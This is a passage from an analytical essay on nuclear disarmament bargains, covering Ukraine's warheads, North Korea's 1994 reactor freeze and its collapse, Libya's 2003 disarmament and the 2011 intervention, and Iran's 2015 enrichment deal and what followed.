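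Yurii Kostenko, who led the pro-nuclear group in the Rada, thought that even weapons Ukraine couldn't fire made its territory safer. That may have been true for a few years, since an attacker couldn't be certain what the Ukrainians had managed to do with them. But many of the warheads were due to expire by the end of the 1990s, well over a decade before Russia moved into Crimea in 2014. To deter Russia then, Ukraine would have needed new or rebuilt warheads, and it never had the nuclear industry to sustain them.

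If Ukraine had somehow built that industry, nuclear weapons might well have deterred Russia's march on Kyiv in 2022. It's harder to see how they would have stopped the seizure of Crimea, which Russian troops without insignia carried out quickly and with little shooting. Ukraine would have had to threaten nuclear war against a far larger nuclear power over a peninsula it would mostly have lost before the threat could take effect.

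Budjeryn argues that giving up the weapons was right for Ukraine as well as for the world. Current (2023) contrasts this view with the hindsight of many commentators after the invasion. She writes that a Ukraine that had refused to join the NPT would differ from today's Ukraine in more than having nuclear weapons. According to Pifer, it would probably have missed out in the 1990s on its partnership with NATO, large-scale Western aid and support for loans from the International Monetary Fund, among other things. Budjeryn also thinks that nuclear weapons shaped the war of 2022, but that Russia's were the ones that mattered, because fear of escalation kept Western troops out.

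Her account is consistent with a narrower criticism, that Ukraine settled for too little. It probably could have got more money by holding out. A promise to defend it was less likely, since American officials had refused even to put the weaker assurances into a treaty, and Ukraine's bargaining position was weakening every year. Pifer concedes that neither American nor Ukrainian officials foresaw what Russia would do, and that the outcome could well have been different if people in Kyiv had seriously expected an invasion.

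## North Korea's reactor freeze, 1994 to 2006

In 1994 the American government considered an air strike on North Korea's reactor. Unlike Ukraine, which had no military means of resisting a stronger country that wanted its warheads, North Korea could retaliate, because thousands of its guns could reach Seoul, the South Korean capital. The United States and North Korea made a deal instead, in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two modern reactors. The freeze held for eight years before collapsing in late 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

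### The programme at Yongbyon

Plutonium builds up in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. To use it in a bomb, a country has to remove the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. In April 1984 the CIA concluded that a reactor under construction at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, could produce a significant amount of weapons-grade plutonium. *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher 2019), a history by a former CIA analyst, shows how hard it was to tell what the reactor was for. The reactor resembled Britain's Calder Hall, which made plutonium for the military and also generated electricity. Its fuel corroded in cooling ponds, so North Korea would have had to reprocess the fuel even if it did not want a bomb.

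North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) only in 1992. It told them it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. The inspectors suspected it had separated more, and American imagery showed what looked like camouflaged waste sites that might hold evidence of this. When the agency asked to see them, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision in June, after talks with the United States. In November American intelligence agencies judged it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two nuclear weapons, though the State Department's analysts dissented.

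In spring 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor. The spent fuel held enough plutonium for four or five bombs according to Froscher, or five or six according to the Pentagon. American officials expected North Korea to start reprocessing the fuel within months.

### The strike plan and the guns

Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, described the American plan to strike Yongbyon in Frontline's *Examining the Lessons of the 1994 U.S.-North Korea Deal*, a collection of interviews. Planners studied each building and worked out where a precision weapon would have to hit to destroy it. They were confident that they could wreck the reactor and entomb the plutonium without spreading radioactive debris downwind. The Pentagon intended to use cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t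 go to war* (2017).

North Korea's defence was a counter-threat against South Korea. A technical defence would have been little use, because the American government wanted to destroy Yongbyon, not use it. Seoul is barely thirty miles from the border zone, as the foreign-policy analyst Ted Galen Carpenter notes. Ashton Carter described a million North Korean soldiers along that border, with thousands of artillery pieces and Scud missiles aimed at the South. In April 1994 South Korea's defence minister told his American counterpart, William Perry, that another war would leave South Korea "totally wiped out", according to a cable published by the National Security Archive (2014).

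American officials expected to win such a war, but with very heavy casualties. The Pentagon estimated that 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military personnel would be killed or wounded in the first three months, according to an iNFOnews article that cites *The Two Koreas*, a history by the journalist Don Oberdorfer. A Los Angeles Times review of the book, also titled *THE TWO KOREAS*, gives an estimate of 1 million dead, including more than 100,000 American soldiers, and a cost of over $100 billion. The first estimate covers only military casualties and includes the wounded, so the two are not directly comparable. Ashton Carter recalled expecting "many, many tens of thousands of deaths", so the officials' expectations seem to have varied widely.

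The obvious weakness of the counter-threat was that carrying it out would have been suicidal. Ashton Carter said the United States could have warned North Korea in advance that attacking the South would mean the end of its regime. North Korea's leaders might then have accepted the loss of Yongbyon, but the American government would have had to risk Seoul on their restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington valued destroying Yongbyon at 100 and avoiding a second Korean war at 1,000. Even a strike that was certain to succeed would be a mistake if the chance of war were more than one in ten, and Perry thought retaliation "quite likely".

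Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, seems to have understood this. John Cushman, a retired American general, argued in the Nautilus Institute's *Military Options in Korea's End Game* that Kim met any hint of force with threats of drastic action and tried to make an invasion of the South look believable. Cushman wrote that Kim must have been pleased to read in December 1993 that the head of the American air force couldn't say whether his side would stop an attack before it reached Seoul.

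Perry set the strike plan aside without formally rejecting it. In the 2003 Frontline interview *William Perry*, he said the administration was willing to risk war but not to start one. It proposed sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war, and Perry recommended large reinforcements to reduce casualties if fighting began. He was briefing President Clinton on the options when former President Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang to say that Kim was ready to halt the programme.

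Each side therefore threatened the other. North Korea faced sanctions and a possible strike, while the American government faced the risk of war and of a nuclear-armed North Korea. Critics in Washington later said their own government had given in to blackmail.

### What the two sides exchanged

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. It was a political agreement rather than a treaty, so Clinton didn't need the Senate's approval. North Korea agreed to freeze its working 5-megawatt reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel fabrication plant at Yongbyon. It also agreed to stop building two larger reactors, a 50-megawatt one at Yongbyon and a 200-megawatt one at Taechon.

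In return, the United States promised to arrange for two light-water reactors with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. Reactors of this type are less suited to making bomb material. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year to make up for the electricity it was forgoing. South Korea was to pay most of the reactors' cost, with a large contribution from Japan.

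The table gives the order of steps, based on the text and the American talking points in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* (1994).

| When | North Korea | United States and its partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within one month | Freezes the facilities and lets the IAEA monitor them | |
| Within three months | Reduces barriers to trade and investment | Reduce the same barriers and begin oil deliveries |
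| First year | Keeps the freeze | Deliver 150,000 tons of oil |
| Each later year until the first reactor is ready | Keeps the freeze | Deliver 500,000 tons of oil |
| Once a reactor supply contract is concluded | Readmits routine inspectors to sites outside the freeze | Build the reactors |
| When a "significant portion" of the reactor project is complete | Accounts fully for its past plutonium production | Deliver key nuclear components afterwards |
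| When the reactor project is complete (target 2003) | Finishes dismantling the frozen facilities | |

Both sides also agreed to move towards normal diplomatic relations, and the United States agreed to give formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons.

North Korea gave up much less at the start than Ukraine did. It didn't have to dismantle anything for years, and the spent fuel stayed in the country, so it could restart the programme if the other side stopped delivering what it had promised. It couldn't have used its artillery to enforce the deal, because a threat to shell Seoul might deter an air strike, but nobody would have believed it over a late oil shipment. The freeze left the artillery intact, so North Korea could accept the freeze without becoming much easier to attack.

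### Late oil and later reactors

Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, says that both sides generally kept to the hard parts of the deal (the freeze, the oil and the reactors), which he distinguishes from its softer promises of better relations. Inspectors confirmed the freeze from November 1994, and American specialists worked with North Koreans to seal the spent fuel in canisters.

Most of the promised oil arrived, but deliveries were unreliable. In *Heavy Fuel Oil Delivered to North Korea Under the Agreed Framework*, Jones (1999) testified to Congress that North Korea had received 1.9 million tons, at a cost of $222 million, by the end of July 1999. The promised amounts added up to 2.15 million tons by that October, so the total was nearly on schedule. But shipments were irregular for the first three years because the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the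 international consortium that carried out the deal, often lacked the money. Many in Congress disliked the agreement and resisted funding the oil. Perry paid for the first shipment from an emergency defence fund, and legislators criticised him for bypassing them.

By 1998 KEDO was $47 million in debt. North Korea responded to late oil deliveries by starting maintenance work at its reprocessing plant, according to the opening statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-652*, and warned of "unpredictable" consequences. American officials also thought North Korea had used perhaps 5 percent of the oil for unauthorised purposes. When the meters failed for three months at the plant that burned the most oil, the plant's reported consumption rose sharply, then returned to normal after KEDO repaired them.

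The reactors were much further behind. KEDO poured the first concrete in August 2002, a few months before the first reactor was supposed to be finished, and by then expected to finish it in 2008 at the earliest. South Korean and Japanese voters disliked paying for the project, and North Korea gave them more reasons to object, notably by firing a missile over Japan in August 1998. 38 North's *KEDO* (2021), by a former participant in the project, lists further obstacles. North Korea's electricity grid needed an expensive upgrade, the suppliers lacked adequate insurance against an accident, and the US Senate had not yet approved an agreement that would allow delivery of the key parts.

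The two sides also disagreed about the order of steps. The American government wanted the IAEA to start checking North Korea's past plutonium production early, because the work would take three or four years. North Korea wanted to see substantial progress on the reactors first, as the agreement allowed. It said it would not admit the inspectors for at least three years, according to a Japanese newspaper report cited in *KEDO Pours Concrete for North Korean Nuclear Reactor* (Kerr, 2002). Each side could therefore blame the other for holding up the project.

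The political promises fared worst. Republicans won control of Congress within weeks of the signing, and Perry thought a peace agreement or diplomatic recognition had no chance in the new Congress. The United States lifted few sanctions, which disappointed North Korea. North Korea also contributed to the failure by backing away from an exchange of liaison offices, according to Gallucci, partly because of the cost of an office in Washington.

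### The collapse, 2002 to 2006

Inspectors at Yongbyon could confirm that its reactor was idle, but they couldn't rule out secret work elsewhere. In 1998 American defence intelligence identified an underground complex at Kumchang-ri as a possible copy of Yongbyon. In 1999 North Korea admitted American inspectors to the site in return for 400,000 tons of food aid, and they found neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant.

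There was more evidence for the suspicion about uranium. Enriching uranium in centrifuges gives a country a way to make a bomb without a reactor. By the late 1990s American agencies had information that North Korea was getting centrifuge technology from Pakistan, though at the end of the Clinton administration they apparently still considered the work to be research. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun seeking materials in large quantities in 2001 and was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by mid-decade.

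The American envoy James Kelly took the accusation to Pyongyang in October 2002. He said North Korea must immediately dismantle the enrichment programme before talks could continue, but didn't show the North Koreans the evidence. They denied having such a programme, and the next day a senior official gave an ambiguous reply that the Americans took as an admission.

The deal then collapsed within weeks. On 14 November KEDO announced that it would halt the oil shipments, and the last one arrived on 10 December. Two days later North Korea said it would restart Yongbyon. It cut the IAEA's seals on 22 December, expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. By the end of June it had reprocessed the stored fuel and had enough new plutonium for four or five weapons. In October it said it was using the plutonium to build a "nuclear deterrent".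 KEDO formally ended the reactor project in May 2006, and North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October that year.

Stopping the oil was a poor way to punish North Korea for enriching uranium. North Korea received the oil in exchange for freezing its plutonium program, so ending the shipments freed the country to use bomb material it already had in canisters. The uranium plant was probably still years from producing any. A military strike also became less useful over time, while North Korea's guns remained near Seoul. Ashton Carter and Perry warned in *The Crisis Last Time* (The New York Times, January 2003) that North Korea could move the plutonium anywhere once it had extracted it.

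### Did North Korea cheat, or did Washington fail to deliver?

Thomas Hubbard, the American ambassador in Seoul when the deal collapsed, blamed North Korea. He told Frontline that it might have been working on its secret enrichment programme as early as 1995. Others dispute whether this work broke the agreement, which doesn't mention uranium. But the agreement did require North Korea to take steps to implement its 1992 declaration with South Korea, which banned enrichment facilities. Lim Dong-won, a South Korean envoy, argued that research alone wouldn't be a breach, but it's hard to extend that defence to a production plant.

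38 North blames Washington, saying the Bush administration pushed KEDO "off a cliff". Bush suspended talks when he took office in 2001, and in January 2002 he named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". That probably made American threats more believable but also made it harder to believe any promise to leave North Korea alone, which is Pauly's assurance dilemma. 38 North also argues that the reactors mattered to Kim Jong Il, who had succeeded his father in 1994, mainly as visible proof that the United States meant to change the relationship. If so, each year of delay in building them gave him more reason to doubt that intention.

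North Korea was acquiring centrifuge technology before Bush took office, so he probably doesn't deserve all the blame for the deal's collapse. But the freeze is hard to explain if North Korea never intended to comply. A government that wanted an arsenal as fast as possible would hardly have left several bombs' worth of plutonium under IAEA seal and two larger reactors unfinished for eight years. North Korea was most likely hedging. It kept the part of the bargain that inspectors could check and that brought in oil, while preparing another route to a bomb in case the deal failed.

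North Korea's motive for hedging is less clear. Perry said he couldn't tell what was "really in their mind". North Korea had reason to doubt that the deal would outlast a change of president, but it might have wanted a secret programme even if the reactors had been on schedule. Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, notes that some scholars blame the slow progress on the reactors, then adds that North Korea "cheated anyway". The slow progress and the cheating each made the other side's suspicions more reasonable.

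### What the freeze bought, and what came after

Hubbard estimated that without the freeze North Korea might have made as many as 100 warheads by 2003. That is probably near the upper end of what was possible. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea's Nuclear Threat Challenges the World and Tests America's Resolve*, an advocacy paper from February 1994, projected that the 50-megawatt reactor would yield plutonium for about six bombs a year, perhaps from 1995. At that rate, seven years of operation from 1996 would have produced enough plutonium for about 40 bombs. Reaching 100 would have required the Taechon reactor to work as well, and North Korea might have finished either reactor late or not at all.

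At a minimum, the freeze kept four or five bombs' worth of plutonium out of use from 1994 until 2003 and stopped the small reactor from making more. Its effect on the two larger reactors outlasted the deal, and North Korea never completed them. The American government got a good return on a few hundred million dollars' worth of oil, although the deal failed in its main aim of ending the weapons programme.

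North Korea has since carried out five more nuclear tests, the last in 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had assembled about 50 warheads and had enough material for up to 40 more. In September 2022 Kim Jong Un, who succeeded Kim Jong Il, vowed never to give up nuclear weapons, as his government adopted a law on their use. North Korean officials cite Libya's disarmament as a reason to keep them. Pauly thinks demanding disarmament now makes war more likely, because it undercuts the promise that North Korea will be safe if it doesn't use its weapons. He favours the South Korean government's more modest aim of freezing the arsenal at its present size.

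## Libya's weapons programmes, 2003 to 2011

In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within three months it had let American and British teams remove centrifuges, uranium gas, warhead designs and its longest-range missiles. This left Libya unable to go back to its nuclear programme if the deal collapsed, whereas North Korea could return to making plutonium when its own deal did. Libya received most of its rewards over the next two and a half years. But what mattered most to Muammar Qaddafi was the assurance that the American and British governments would not try to overthrow him, which they would have to keep for as long as he stayed in power.

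### What Libya had

Qaddafi first tried to buy a finished bomb. China, Pakistan and India all turned him down in the 1970s, as Pauly recounts. By the late 1990s his government was buying the parts of a uranium enrichment plant from the black-market network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. In late 2001 or early 2002 it paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a ready-to-run plant with 10,000 advanced centrifuges. The package included training, uranium gas and a Chinese warhead design.

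Libya never got close to running this plant. It had two complete advanced centrifuges and had linked nine older ones into a working chain, and in 2002 it tested centrifuges with no uranium inside. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States* notes that the IAEA found no evidence of any step towards building the weapon itself. American intelligence agencies had thought Libya might have a warhead by 2007, but later judged that they had overestimated its progress.

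The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls the project "a plan" more than a programme. But Qaddafi told a summit in July 2009 that Libya had been close to making a bomb, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011), and Pauly finds that Libyan leaders in 2003 believed they were only a few years away. Qaddafi's belief explains more about what he wanted in return than the state of the machines does.

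Libya had real but crude chemical weapons. It declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, along with 1,390 tonnes of chemical ingredients and 3,563 empty bombs. It had stopped production in 1990. Its longest-range missiles were five Scud-Cs, which could fly 800 kilometres.

### From Lockerbie to the *BBC China*

For most of the 1990s, Libya could not have won relief by giving up these weapons. In December 1988 a bomb had destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland, killing 270 people. Britain and the United States indicted two Libyan intelligence agents, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992. Libyan officials told Braut-Hegghammer that they had tried to offer up the nuclear programme before those sanctions began and got a cool reception. Pauly accepts that his assurance dilemma doesn't explain this period. The American government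 wanted Qaddafi gone, so no concession from him would have satisfied it.

In August 1998 the two governments separated the disputes. The UN sanctions would end if Libya settled the Lockerbie case, while America's sanctions would depend on Libya's weapons programmes. Qaddafi suspected a trap, and he handed over the suspects in April 1999 only after Nelson Mandela and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, passed on assurances that the trial would not be used to undermine his regime.

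Secret talks with the United States opened a month later. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, wrote that Libya offered to end its weapons programmes at the first session, although one version of his account mentions only chemical weapons. The Americans didn't take up the offer. The families of the Lockerbie victims wanted compensation and an admission of responsibility first, and in 2000 the Clinton administration suspended the talks, fearing a leak during the presidential campaign.

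In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam approached MI6, the British intelligence service, about "clearing the air". Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 met the Libyans four times by early September but made little progress. At the last meeting, Qaddafi angrily denied having weapons of mass destruction.

In early October, the CIA's sources inside Khan's network identified a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya aboard a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. The ship docked at the Italian port of Taranto, where American and British officials removed five containers and let it continue. John Bolton, an under secretary of state who knew nothing of the talks, planned to announce the seizure at a press conference. The CIA's director stopped him, and Kappes and Allen told the Libyans privately instead.

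Inspectors arrived in Libya within two weeks, but Libyan officials still claimed that the nuclear work was for generating electricity. On 20 November, in England, Kappes gave Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of Libya's nuclear programme. When the inspectors returned in December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted a bomb and handed over the warhead designs.

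### What left the country, and what Libya got

On 19 December Libya's government announced that it would give up both programmes "with its own free will", limit its missiles to a range of 300 kilometres and admit international inspectors. The table lists Libya's main steps alongside the American ones, with dates and quantities from the Arms Control Association.

| When | What Libya gave up | What the United States gave |
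| --- | --- | --- |
| January–February 2004 | About 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including uranium gas and the two advanced centrifuges | End of the ban on travel to Libya |
| March–April 2004 | 13 kg of highly enriched uranium, sent to Russia; five Scud-C missiles; more than 3,300 empty chemical bombs | Permission for most trade |
| June–September 2004 | Access for the final checks | A liaison office in Tripoli; end of most remaining sanctions; release of frozen assets |
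| May–July 2006 | The last 3 kg of unused highly enriched uranium | Full diplomatic relations; removal from the list of state sponsors of terrorism |
| December 2009 | The last 5.2 kg of highly enriched uranium, contained in spent fuel | |
| October 2010–February 2011 | About 13.5 tonnes of mustard agent | |

The American energy secretary said in March 2004 that the first airlift carried 5 percent of what the United States would eventually recover, which implies a total of about 500 tonnes. That September, an American official told Congress that checking Libya's disarmament was "essentially complete".

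Libya's exchange was much faster and more one-sided than Ukraine's, which involved monthly shipments of warheads. In the first few months, Libya gave up nearly everything that might have led to a nuclear weapon, before most of the sanctions were lifted.

### Why Qaddafi agreed

President George W. Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the invasion of Iraq with persuading Libya to give up its weapons programmes. In the 2004 election debates, Cheney said that Libya announced the decision five days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein.

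Libya had shown inspectors its most secret work before Saddam Hussein was captured, which counts against the claim that his capture brought about the deal. Seeing Saddam on television made Qaddafi hesitate. He suggested postponing the announcement and asked again for a promise that he wouldn't be next. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, spent half an hour on the telephone persuading him to go ahead. The capture probably made Qaddafi more afraid of refusing, but it also made him more afraid of complying. The assurance dilemma suggests that a threat that raises both fears may win no extra concession.

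A broader version of Cheney's argument is harder to dismiss, because American troops were already massing on Iraq's border when Seif al-Islam approached MI6. But earlier threats had pushed Qaddafi towards acquiring weapons. In 2001, according to Libya's foreign minister, Bush sent word through Algeria's president that Libya must get rid of its weapons or he would destroy them. Libya bought Khan's plant around that time, and was still importing parts for it six months after Baghdad fell.

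In *Who “Won” Libya?*, the political scientists Jentleson and Whytock conclude that the threat of force was a factor but probably not the most important one. An American official told them that the war in Iraq had a "demonstration effect". They point out that the war also tied down American forces, which may have left Qaddafi safer.

Some accounts give more weight to sanctions and to politics inside Libya. American firms had built much of the oil industry, and their equipment was wearing out. In 1999 the head of the national oil company said his staff had gone to junkyards for parts. By 2003 Libya was pumping half as much oil as at its 1970s peak. Higher prices had roughly doubled its oil income since 1998, so it was hardly desperate. But officials who wanted foreign investment had been gaining influence over those who preferred defiance, and in 1998 Qaddafi sided with those who wanted investment.

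This explains Libya's offer in 1999 much better than an invasion four years later can, and it also explains why Libya agreed in August 2003 to pay $2.7 billion to the Lockerbie families. It doesn't explain why a government so keen to end sanctions would spend heavily on centrifuges. Pauly argues that Qaddafi wanted relief but feared that the United States would punish him whatever he did, so he kept buying the means to defend himself in case the talks failed.

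According to Pauly, the talks succeeded once the Americans and British had dealt with that fear. They kept Bolton out and did not tell Israel, which might have bombed the sites. They also showed the Libyans how much they already knew, and the Libyans repeatedly admitted only what they had learned the other side could prove. Jentleson and Whytock similarly find that Libya asked at every stage for reassurance that the aim was to change its policies and not its government. They call the replies "absolutely crucial".

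The seizure of the *BBC China* is Pauly's best evidence, but it fits more than one explanation. Seif al-Islam said after the deal that the quiet handling of the seizure had convinced his father that the two governments weren't looking for a pretext to attack. By then, Libya had good reason to flatter its new friends and to deny that it had given in. Qaddafi also learned from the seizure that his only supplier was compromised and that the programme might never be finished. According to a Libyan transcript that journalists found after the regime fell, Kappes delivered a message of friendship from Bush in the Cotswolds. He also remarked that in other circumstances the secretary of state might have taken the recording to the UN, as he had taken the case against Iraq.

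Pauly admits he has little direct evidence of how Libya's leaders interpreted the efforts to keep Bolton and Israel away. But the record supports a modest version of his claim, since threats had failed for years and Qaddafi was still asking for reassurance in the last days of the talks. Reassurance might not have been enough without the sanctions or an American army in Iraq.

### Complaints and hidden shells

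The United States delivered most of what it had promised. It also dropped its objection to Libya's joining the World Trade Organization, as Arms Control Today reported in 2004. Britain and Libya agreed in a joint letter of June 2006 to refrain from the threat or use of force against each other's "territorial integrity or political independence", but the American government never signed anything comparable.

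Libya complained mainly that the rewards were late and too small. The United States kept Libya on its terrorism list until 2006, partly because American prosecutors had alleged a Libyan plot to kill the crown prince of Saudi Arabia. In 2007 Qaddafi told the BBC that Libya had not been properly rewarded and that Iran and North Korea would therefore not follow its example.

That June Qaddafi's government pulled out of a contract under which the United States was to pay most of the cost of an incinerator for the mustard agent. Bollfrass reports in *Libya Backs Out of CW Destruction Agreement* that the stated reasons were liability, cost-sharing and ownership of the equipment afterwards. An American official suspected that Qaddafi also resented a fuel-oil deal that North Korea had won four months earlier.

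By November 2009 Libya had few ways left to apply pressure. That month it used one of them, refusing at short notice to let a plane take its remaining highly enriched uranium to Russia. According to a leaked embassy cable, Seif al-Islam told the American ambassador that Libya was "fed up" with the slow pace of the relationship. The uranium stayed in Libya for a month, alarming American experts, before his father's government allowed it to leave.

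Libya had not fully kept its side of the deal either. In November 2011, after Qaddafi's death, the new government told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons that it had found two stockpiles he had never declared. An inventory from 2013 lists 1.6 tonnes of mustard agent loaded into shells and bombs. These munitions presumably came from the undeclared stockpiles, since the bombs Libya declared in 2004 were all empty.

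It is unclear whether Qaddafi kept his undeclared chemical weapons as insurance. In early 2011 he also still had about 11 tonnes of declared agent, because Libya had started destroying it only the previous October. These stockpiles didn't deter NATO, and neither side used chemical weapons in the war.

### Did the intervention break the deal?

In February 2011 protests against Qaddafi turned into an armed rebellion, and his forces tried to crush it. On 17 March the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. *NATO's Libya Campaign 2011* (Wedgwood and Dorn, 2015) assesses this mandate against the principles of just war. American, British and French forces began bombing on 19 March, and NATO kept up the campaign for seven months. Rebels captured and killed Qaddafi on 20 October.

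Pauly thinks the United States and Britain broke their word. Qaddafi had disarmed in return for an assurance that they wouldn't try to remove him, and then they helped to remove him. The scope of the bombing supports this view. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO's main aim was to overthrow the regime, even if that meant more harm to Libyans, and that Qaddafi's forces had not been targeting civilians. Many of the campaign's defenders dispute that account and believe NATO prevented a massacre in Benghazi.

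The opposite view is that the war was unrelated to the deal. The promises of 2003 were about weapons, and the American government largely kept them for seven years. Nobody had promised not to intervene if Qaddafi put down a revolt. Even Britain's letter took its wording from the UN Charter, which allows force authorised by the Security Council. On this reading, NATO breached the letter's terms only if it went beyond its mandate to protect civilians.

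This second answer is probably right about the text, but it would not have comforted Qaddafi, because a ruler who gives up a weapon to avoid being overthrown doesn't much care what reason his attackers give. The assurance was narrow partly because the negotiators had separated Lockerbie from the weapons, which let Libya settle one dispute at a time. Settling a dispute protected Libya only from punishment over that dispute, and the deal never covered Qaddafi's treatment of his own people.

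The debate in the White House suggests that the earlier promise had little influence. Pauly compares the memoirs of President Barack Obama and several of his advisers and finds that none of the senior officials at the decisive meeting seems to have raised the 2003 deal. Obama recalls that a few younger staff members worried that an attack might persuade countries such as Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on. Bush and Blair, who had wanted Libya to be an example to others, had left office, and their successors seem to have forgotten the promise rather than decided to break it.

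Qaddafi probably would not have had a bomb by 2011 even if he had refused the deal. Khan's network collapsed within months of the *BBC China* seizure, and Libya had made little progress even with its help. A refusal would also have kept the American sanctions in place and risked an attack on the sites the CIA already knew about. But NATO would have been less sure what he possessed, and that might have made it more cautious.

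### The "Libya model" abroad

Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the American government had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and then "swallowed it up by force", and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and shipping it to the West. After North Korea's fourth nuclear test, in January 2016, its state news agency cited the fates of Qaddafi and Saddam as proof of what happens to governments that give up their weapons programmes.

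The argument nearly stopped a summit between President Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un in 2018. Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, said in April that the administration had "the Libya model from 2003, 2004" in mind for North Korea. He meant a quick and complete handover, with rewards afterwards. In May a senior North Korean diplomat, Kim Kye Gwan, rejected the comparison and said his government might reconsider the summit.

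Trump tried to calm the dispute but made it worse. He said that he wasn't following the Libya model, but he described it as the "total decimation" of a country and said it would probably happen to North Korea if there was no deal. He was evidently thinking of the 2011 intervention rather than the 2003 disarmament agreement. Bush had used Libya to show that a country which disarmed would be safe, but Trump was now using it as a threat. Vice President Mike Pence repeated the warning, another North Korean official called Pence a "political dummy", and Trump cancelled the summit on 24 May. He revived it within days and met Kim in Singapore on 12 June.

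These statements show that Libya had become a useful argument, but they are weak evidence that it changed anyone's decisions. A government that wants to keep its weapons has good reason to cite Qaddafi, whether or not his fate influenced it. North Korea had tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, before the intervention. In February 2012, four months after Qaddafi's death, it agreed to suspend tests and enrichment at Yongbyon in return for American food aid, though the deal collapsed within weeks when North Korea announced a satellite launch. It had also distrusted early handovers before Libya disarmed, insisting in 1994 on keeping its spent fuel until late in the process.

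Iran's 2015 agreement suggests that Libya's experience did not end the chances of such deals. Khamenei complained about American "backpedaling", yet his government accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Unlike Libya, Iran kept thousands of its centrifuges.

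## Iran's enriched uranium, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Donald Trump took the United States out of that agreement in 2018 and bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. That June the American and Iranian governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but they were fighting again within weeks. By December the American navy was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran probably still had most of the uranium it had enriched nearly to weapons grade.

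### From reactor fuel to bomb material

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Many power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and Iran's 2015 agreement set a limit within that range, at 3.67 percent. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as highly enriched, and weapon designers want about 90 percent.

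These percentages understate how much of the enrichment work has been done. In natural uranium roughly one atom in 140 is uranium-235, and enrichment means removing the other 139. At 3.67 percent the ratio is one in 27, so the centrifuges have removed about 113 of the unwanted atoms. At 20 percent it is one in five, and at 60 percent three in five. A country with uranium at 60 percent has done about 99 percent of the work of reaching 90 percent. By the IAEA's yardstick, about 42 kilograms at 60 percent would be enough for one bomb once enriched to 90 percent.

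Such a stockpile is easy to move. Iran keeps it as uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature, in cylinders about the size of a scuba tank. The 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent that Iran had in mid-2025 would take up about 130 litres in this form, less than a bathtub holds. The cylinders have to be kept apart to prevent a chain reaction, but a few trucks could carry them all. They also give off little radiation, which makes them hard to detect from a distance.

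### The exchange of 2015

Iran concluded the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on 14 July 2015. For 15 years, Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67 percent, so it had to give up nearly all of its roughly 10 tonnes of enriched uranium. It also cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, stopped enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

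In return, the United States and the European Union lifted their main sanctions on Iran's oil and banks, and the UN Security Council ended its own. Iran regained the use of frozen assets, and the US Treasury thought it could spend about $50 billion of them. If Iran cheated, any of the other governments could bring the UN sanctions back, and none could veto that.

Iran had to act before it got sanctions relief. It shipped about 11 tonnes of material to Russia in December 2015, and the sanctions ended on 16 January 2016, the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps. Libya had also disarmed before most of its rewards arrived, but Iran kept a working enrichment plant that it could expand if the other side reneged.

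Pauly uses the bargaining over Iran's programme to argue that assurance works, and the history of the talks fits his argument. By 2012 Iran was under heavy sanctions and Israel was openly considering an attack, yet Iran kept adding centrifuges. In September 2013 President Barack Obama told the United Nations that he was not seeking to change Iran's regime. An interim agreement that November let the two sides test each other with small steps. Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent and began eliminating its stock of that material, while the United States released $4.2 billion in instalments. When senators proposed new sanctions during the talks, Obama threatened a veto.

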